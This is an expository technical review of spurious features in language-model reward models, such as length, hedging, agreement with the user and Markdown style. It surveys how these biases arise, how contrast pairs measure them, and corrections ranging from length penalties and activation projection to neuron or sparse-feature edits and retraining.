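In open preference datasets, the longer response wins 56 to 63 per cent of comparisons (Singhal et al., 2024, cited in Wang, Donoway and Murfet, *Patterning in Practice*, 2026). Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

*Causal confusion* means mistaking something that accompanies good behaviour for what makes it good. Researchers had already noticed isolated cases in learned rewards, but *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) was the first systematic study. In its experiments, rewards learned from preferences failed to produce the desired behaviour on three benchmark tasks.

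In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) worked out when this happens for a model whose score is a weighted sum of features. They studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their setting, DPO's training formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with the scores multiplied by a constant β.

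Let q be the quality of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let l be the same difference in length. As long as score differences are small, unlimited data give length the weight

(2/β) × (E[q²]E[l] − E[ql]E[q]) / (E[q²]E[l²] − E[ql]²)

where E means the average over all comparisons. Moya and colleagues call the effect of the first term on top *mean bias*, because it is positive when chosen responses are longer on average. The second term is *correlation leakage*, which occurs when length and quality tend to go together.

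Suppose q² and l² both average 1, ql averages 0.5, and chosen responses are better by 0.4 on average. If they are also longer by 0.3, the numerator is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so the model learns to reward length. If they are longer by 0.2, their higher quality fully accounts for the extra length, and the weight on length is zero. If an engineer balances the data so that chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average, the numerator is −0.2, and the model learns to penalise length.

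A reward model would give length zero weight if it could measure quality perfectly and the judges followed the Bradley-Terry formula and cared only about quality. In practice, many judges like length for its own sake, and a model can measure length much more easily than quality, so it will probably give length some weight.

More data of the same kind will not remove this weight. Moya and colleagues split the loss in a new setting into an estimation error, which shrinks with more data, and a shift error, which does not. In one test, they trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size and renovation year correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly 92 per cent of the time on similar data, 74 per cent when the irrelevant details no longer correlated with quality,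 and 64 per cent when the correlation was reversed.

### Testing with contrast pairs

A *contrast pair* consists of two responses that differ in one feature and, as nearly as possible, in nothing else. An engineer can use such pairs to test for a spurious feature in three steps:

1. Take questions with known answers, and collect a correct and an incorrect response to each.
2. Rewrite the correct response to add the feature.
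3. Compare how often the reward model prefers each version of the correct response to the incorrect one.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models in this way: three from the recent Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older model built on DeBERTa. The length test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the padded correct ones 477. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer.

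| Reward model | Concise correct answer (%) | Padded correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

The older model has the familiar bias toward long answers. It does no better than chance when the correct answer is concise but usually picks it when it is much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias, so padding a correct answer makes them more likely to choose a wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, which Fein and colleagues conclude can overcorrect. The formula above suggests one possible cause, since balancing lengths in the data can produce a negative weight on length.

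This test measures whether length makes the model prefer a wrong answer, which is a narrower question than whether length affects the score. The padded versions include more explanation, and some readers might reasonably prefer them.

Fein and colleagues tested for three other biases:

- *Hedging.* Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The models also generally preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge.
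- *Position.* Moving the correct answer among the options in a multiple-choice question changed accuracy by 2 to 28 per cent. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first option over the last.
- *Agreement with the user.* The researchers selected questions that each reward model answered correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases.

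RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, applies a similar idea to style. It presents correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short text, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. Wang, Donoway and Murfet explain that the correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the incorrect response in Normal ones, and the plainer style in Hard ones. A large gap between Easy and Hard accuracy therefore shows that a reward model relies on style.

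Contrast pairs can only test for features that somebody has thought of. The programs that Chen and He and their colleagues developed to explain reward models in plain language could suggest more. Some features are also hard to add by rewriting. To test whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The average strength of the correlations was only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37.

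### Correlations within prompts

An engineer can also look for length bias in responses that a language model produces naturally, by drawing many responses to each prompt, calculating the correlation between score and length for each prompt, and averaging the correlations.

As with the cooking and tax answers, pooling responses across prompts before measuring the correlation between length and reward can reverse its sign. Suppose essays are longer and score higher than replies to quick questions, but the longer response to each prompt scores lower. The pooled correlation can then be strongly positive. An engineer who relied on it and subtracted points for length would worsen the existing bias against longer responses.

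The AllenAI model's apparent sensitivity to length depended on how it was measured. Its scores had a correlation of 0.37 with length across all the responses in RewardBench 2, another benchmark for reward models. Within prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the correlation was −0.06. On the maths problems, padding a correct answer lowered the model's accuracy by 25 points.

Best-of-N selection and training with a penalty depend only on score differences within a prompt, so the correlation between length and score within prompts is usually the more useful measure. However, it does not show that length itself raises the score, because longer answers might also be more accurate or sound more confident.

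### Subtracting a measured feature from the score

The simplest correction is a *length penalty*. The engineer counts the characters in a response, multiplies by a fixed rate and subtracts the result from the score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − 0.001 × (number of characters in y)

A response of 2,000 characters therefore loses two points. Whether that is a large penalty depends on the reward model. On RewardBench 2, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses was 2.8 points for the AllenAI model and 10.7 for Skywork's Qwen 8B model. Both models already penalised padded answers in the maths test, so a length penalty would probably make them do worse there.

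*Linear projection* instead estimates the rate from the reward model's own scores:

1. Score several responses to each prompt, and measure their length and any other features of interest.
2. Subtract each prompt's average from the scores and features.
3. Fit the scores as a weighted sum of the features.
4. Multiply each response's length by the weight on length, and subtract the result from its score.

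The result depends on which features step 3 includes. Suppose the reward is 0.6L + 0.3C, where L is length and C is how confident the response sounds. Both are standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5. A fit that includes both features gives length a weight of 0.6, its *partial coefficient*. A fit on length alone gives a *simple slope* of 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75, because longer responses also tend to sound more confident, which raises the reward.

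Subtracting 0.6L leaves 0.3C. Length no longer directly affects the score, but the score still has a correlation of 0.5 with length because longer responses sound more confident. Subtracting 0.75L leaves −0.15L + 0.3C. This score has no overall correlation with length, but if two responses sound equally confident, the shorter one scores higher.

The choice affects what a policy learns. If L and C are normally distributed among the reference policy's responses, the best policy under a penalty of strength β shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. At β = 1, the shifts in standard deviations are:

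| Reward | Correlation with length | Shift in average length | Shift in average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.6L + 0.3C | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Partial coefficient removed: 0.3C | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Simple slope removed: −0.15L + 0.3C | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |

Removing the simple slope is therefore the better choice if the main aim is to stop responses from growing longer. For fair comparisons between equally confident responses, it is better to remove the partial coefficient and accept some growth in length.

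If a confident tone is also spurious, neither correction is enough, because both raise the reward's correlation with confidence. It goes from 0.76 to 0.87 after removing the simple slope, and to 1 after removing the partial coefficient. The engineer would have to subtract both length and confidence. A real reward model also responds to quality, and if better answers tend to be longer, subtracting the simple slope for length removes some of the reward for quality.

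Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, replace the straight line with a curve, because the effect of length may level off or reverse. Their method treats the score as the true reward plus a bias that depends only on length:

1. Collect a large set of responses with their lengths and scores.
2. At each length, fit a short straight line to the scores of responses with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight.
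3. Reduce the weight of responses whose scores are far from the fitted curve, and fit again. Repeat this several times.
4. Subtract the curve's value at each response's length from its score.

The method needs no human labels or retraining, and it can correct 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised the average score on the original RewardBench by 3.11 points, with the largest gains for the most biased models. Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to label training data for language models. In the combinations they tested, this improved length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a model's responses would be preferred if length made no difference.

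The method assumes that the lengths of two responses provide no information about which is truly better. If longer answers really are better on average, its fitted curve includes some of that quality, and the method subtracts it. The method also fits one curve to all prompts. When Fein and colleagues applied it to their five models, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when pooled across prompts, but rose from 0.10 to 0.116 within prompts.

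### Removing a direction from the model's activations

Before giving a score, a reward model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. Fein and colleagues remove the part of these activations that is associated with a spurious feature. The method is called *null-space projection*:

1. Collect examples with the feature and examples without it, such as padded and concise answers to the same questions.
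2. Record the final-layer activations h for each example at its last token.
3. Subtract the average for examples without the feature from the average for those with it, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, called a *probe*.
4. To remove several features, adjust the probes so that they are at right angles to each other.
5. When scoring a new response, replace h with h − α(p · h)p for each probe, and calculate the reward from the result. The strength α is normally 1, which removes the whole component along p.

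In many reward models, the final step is a weighted sum of the activations, r = w · h. Removing p at full strength then changes the reward to

r′ = r − (w · p)(p · h)

This is a form of linear projection that measures the feature inside the model instead of counting characters. It can correct a bias in either direction, because w · p is positive if the model rewards the feature and negative if the model penalises it.

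A probe for one feature can also capture other features that vary with it, as in the example of length and confidence. Contrast pairs limit this by keeping other features nearly constant. For open-ended prompts, however, Fein and colleagues built the length probe from the two longest and two shortest of 64 natural responses to each prompt, so it also captures whatever tends to accompany length, including any real difference in quality.

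On the maths problems, removing the length direction brought the newer models' accuracy on padded answers closer to their accuracy on concise ones. The AllenAI model's accuracy on padded answers rose from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent. The DeBERTa model's accuracy fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent, which is about chance, so its earlier success had come from length. Removing the hedging direction reduced the average penalty for hedging a correct answer from 22.6 points to almost nothing. The models still tended to prefer direct answers when they judged a question correctly, but preferred hedged answers when they got it wrong.

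These corrections only slightly reduce accuracy on other tasks. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The researchers' statistical test rules out a loss of five points, but that margin is lenient, since about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

On AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Fein and colleagues then used each corrected reward model to choose the best of 64 responses. The length-controlled win rate against the uncorrected model's choices was above 50 per cent for four of the five models, but 46 per cent for the AllenAI model.

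In the same test on GSM8K, the average accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Almost all of this gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent. None of the others changed by more than 0.2 points. This is good evidence that removing the length direction does little harm, but weak evidence that it helps recent reward models choose correct answers.

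Removing a direction completely can also make a reward model worse. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether it had answered correctly. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen 8B model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for its Llama 8B model. Removing them at half strength left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35. An engineer should therefore choose the strength separately for each reward model.

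### Why agreement with the user resisted removal

Fein and colleagues built a probe for agreement in the same way, from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user's suggestion. Removing the agreement feature often reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but it tended to reduce agreement with right ones too. On BigBench questions that Skywork's Qwen 8B model could answer correctly on its own, its acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. On those it could not, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. For the AllenAI model on maths questions, both kinds of error became more common. Acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent, and acceptance of helpful ones fell from 96.3 to 27.6 per cent.

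A further test helps explain why length and agreement differ. The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise each feature from the activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another. They scored each classifier on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For length in the AllenAI model, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so one direction had held almost all the information that a linear classifier could use. The first classifier scored only 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models when distinguishing agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. The models apparently represent both mostly as agreement, so removing the agreement direction also removes the useful signal that the user may be right.

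### Editing neurons and sparse features

Other methods change the activations in earlier layers. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, select individual neurons, each of which contributes one number to the activations. Their method deals with length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text:

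1. Run the reward model on 500 example comparisons, recording every neuron's activation at the last token and measuring the five features.
2. For each feature, find the neurons whose activations have the strongest positive and negative correlations with it.
3. Record the median activation of each selected neuron.
4. When scoring a new response, fix these neurons at their medians.

The method calculates what the scores would be if the selected neurons had the same activations for both responses, which is known in causal analysis as a *controlled direct effect*. This isolates quality only if the neurons carry no other useful information, which a correlation with length cannot establish. The researchers used the same 500 examples to decide how many neurons to hold constant, and settled on fewer than 2 per cent of the total.

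They compared their method against a length penalty and Huang and colleagues' calibration on two small reward models, GRM and FsfairX. The table shows percentage accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Correction | GRM, Easy | GRM, Hard | FsfairX, Easy | FsfairX, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 45.7 | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| Length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 82.4 | 59.6 |
| Fitted length curve | 69.5 | 67.0 | 59.6 | 80.1 |
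| Neuron intervention | 86.2 | 47.6 | 89.0 | 49.0 |

The fitted curve nearly closed the gap for GRM but overcorrected FsfairX, which then did much better when the correct answer was the plainer one. The neuron intervention hardly changed either model. A reward model that relies on style gets some Easy comparisons right for the wrong reason, so removing the bias should lower its Easy score. Shinoda and colleagues present the stable Easy scores as an advantage because their method avoids the usual trade-off, but the table suggests that most of the bias remained.

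The intervention improved some language models trained on the resulting labels. With GRM's labels, Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 47.5 to 50.1 per cent, and its length-controlled win rate from 37.5 to 41.9 per cent. The length penalty produced a higher length-controlled win rate, 44.5 per cent, but lowered the ordinary win rate to 40.2 per cent. The neuron intervention left response length about the same, so shorter answers do not explain the improvement.

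Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, edit features from a *sparse autoencoder*, which expresses activations as a few active features, as in the readable reward model by Zhang and colleagues. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and these features are meant to be more specific. To remove a bias towards Markdown, the method works as follows:

1. Ask a language model to write 500 answers in Markdown, then make plain copies by deleting only the formatting.
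2. Run both versions through the reward model, and use an existing sparse autoencoder to convert the activations in the first ten layers into features.
3. For each feature, calculate the average increase caused by Markdown and how much this varies between pairs. Select the ten features with the largest and most consistent increases.
4. When scoring a new response, set those ten features to zero, convert the features back into activations, and let the reward model continue from there.

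Across six reward models based on Llama, Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on average, while Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 and Normal accuracy by 1.0. Removing a real bias should lower Easy accuracy. The average gap between Easy and Hard shrank from about 42 points to 30, so a large bias remained. This may be partly because the styles in RM-Bench also differ in length and detail, which this edit did not target.

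The method also worked on a bias towards politeness. Adding polite phrases to the worse responses lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 per cent, and editing the relevant features raised it to 66.0 per cent.

An engineer should identify spurious features separately for each reward model. When Sun and colleagues edited the Tulu reward model using Markdown features from another model, Tulu's Hard accuracy rose from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent, but its Easy accuracy fell from 91.9 to 54.2 per cent and its overall accuracy fell from 66.5 to 60.0 per cent.

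They also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations without an autoencoder. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6 and 59.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Their conclusion that separating the activations into sparse features is essential seems too strong, because null-space projection lowered accuracy only slightly without an autoencoder. Their method subtracted the same amount from every response, including plain ones, while null-space projection subtracts only as much of the direction as each response contains.

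### Retraining the reward model

All these corrections leave the reward model's parameters unchanged. Retraining can change which features the model learns, but it takes more computation and requires preference data.

Moya and colleagues propose *tie training*, which adds pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features. They choose the winner of each pair at random, so a model that relies on those features makes confident mistakes, and training reduces the weight it gives them. In the hotel experiment, accuracy stayed at 92 per cent on data similar to the training data. It rose from 74 to 83 per cent when the irrelevant details were no longer correlated with quality, and from 64 to 87 per cent when the correlation was reversed. However, the researchers knew exactly which hotels were equally good, and finding suitable ties in ordinary preference data at scale remains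 an open problem. According to a discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, ties are also only as reliable as the judgement behind them, so ties from careful judges can correct for features that fool hasty judges, but not for features that fool the careful ones too.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet keep the existing comparisons but change how much each one counts. They estimate each comparison's *susceptibility*, which measures how giving it more weight would change the model's errors on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. They then calculate weights that should improve Hard accuracy but reduce Easy accuracy, and retrain the model. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent check because they chose the weights to change results on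 RM-Bench. A benefit of the method is that engineers can see which comparisons it reweighted. The researchers traced an unwanted drop on some safety questions to a small group of training pairs.

Other methods change the structure of the reward model. ODIN (2024) gives the model separate outputs for quality and length, so that a policy can train on the quality output alone, but the engineer must name the spurious feature in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this requirement by dividing the model's internal representation into a causal part, which determines the reward, and a non-causal part. A second network tries to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training removes from that part the information that makes the prediction possible.

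Yang and colleagues report that their reward models were less sensitive to length and to agreement with the user. But length also predicts preferences in most training data, and the training objective alone does not identify length as spurious, so this procedure could put information about length in the causal part.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum et al., 2025) states assumptions under which a model can separate genuine features from spurious ones. If the engineer can measure the spurious feature, and changes in it have a varied enough effect on the spurious part of the representation, the model can recover everything that is independent of the feature. If the feature is length, for example, this would also discard any aspect of quality that varies with length. If the engineer cannot measure the feature, the model can use differences between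 judges instead, keeping only what influences all of them. This assumes that every judge responds to all the genuine features and that no spurious feature influences every judge. If every judge likes longer answers, the method will treat length as part of quality.
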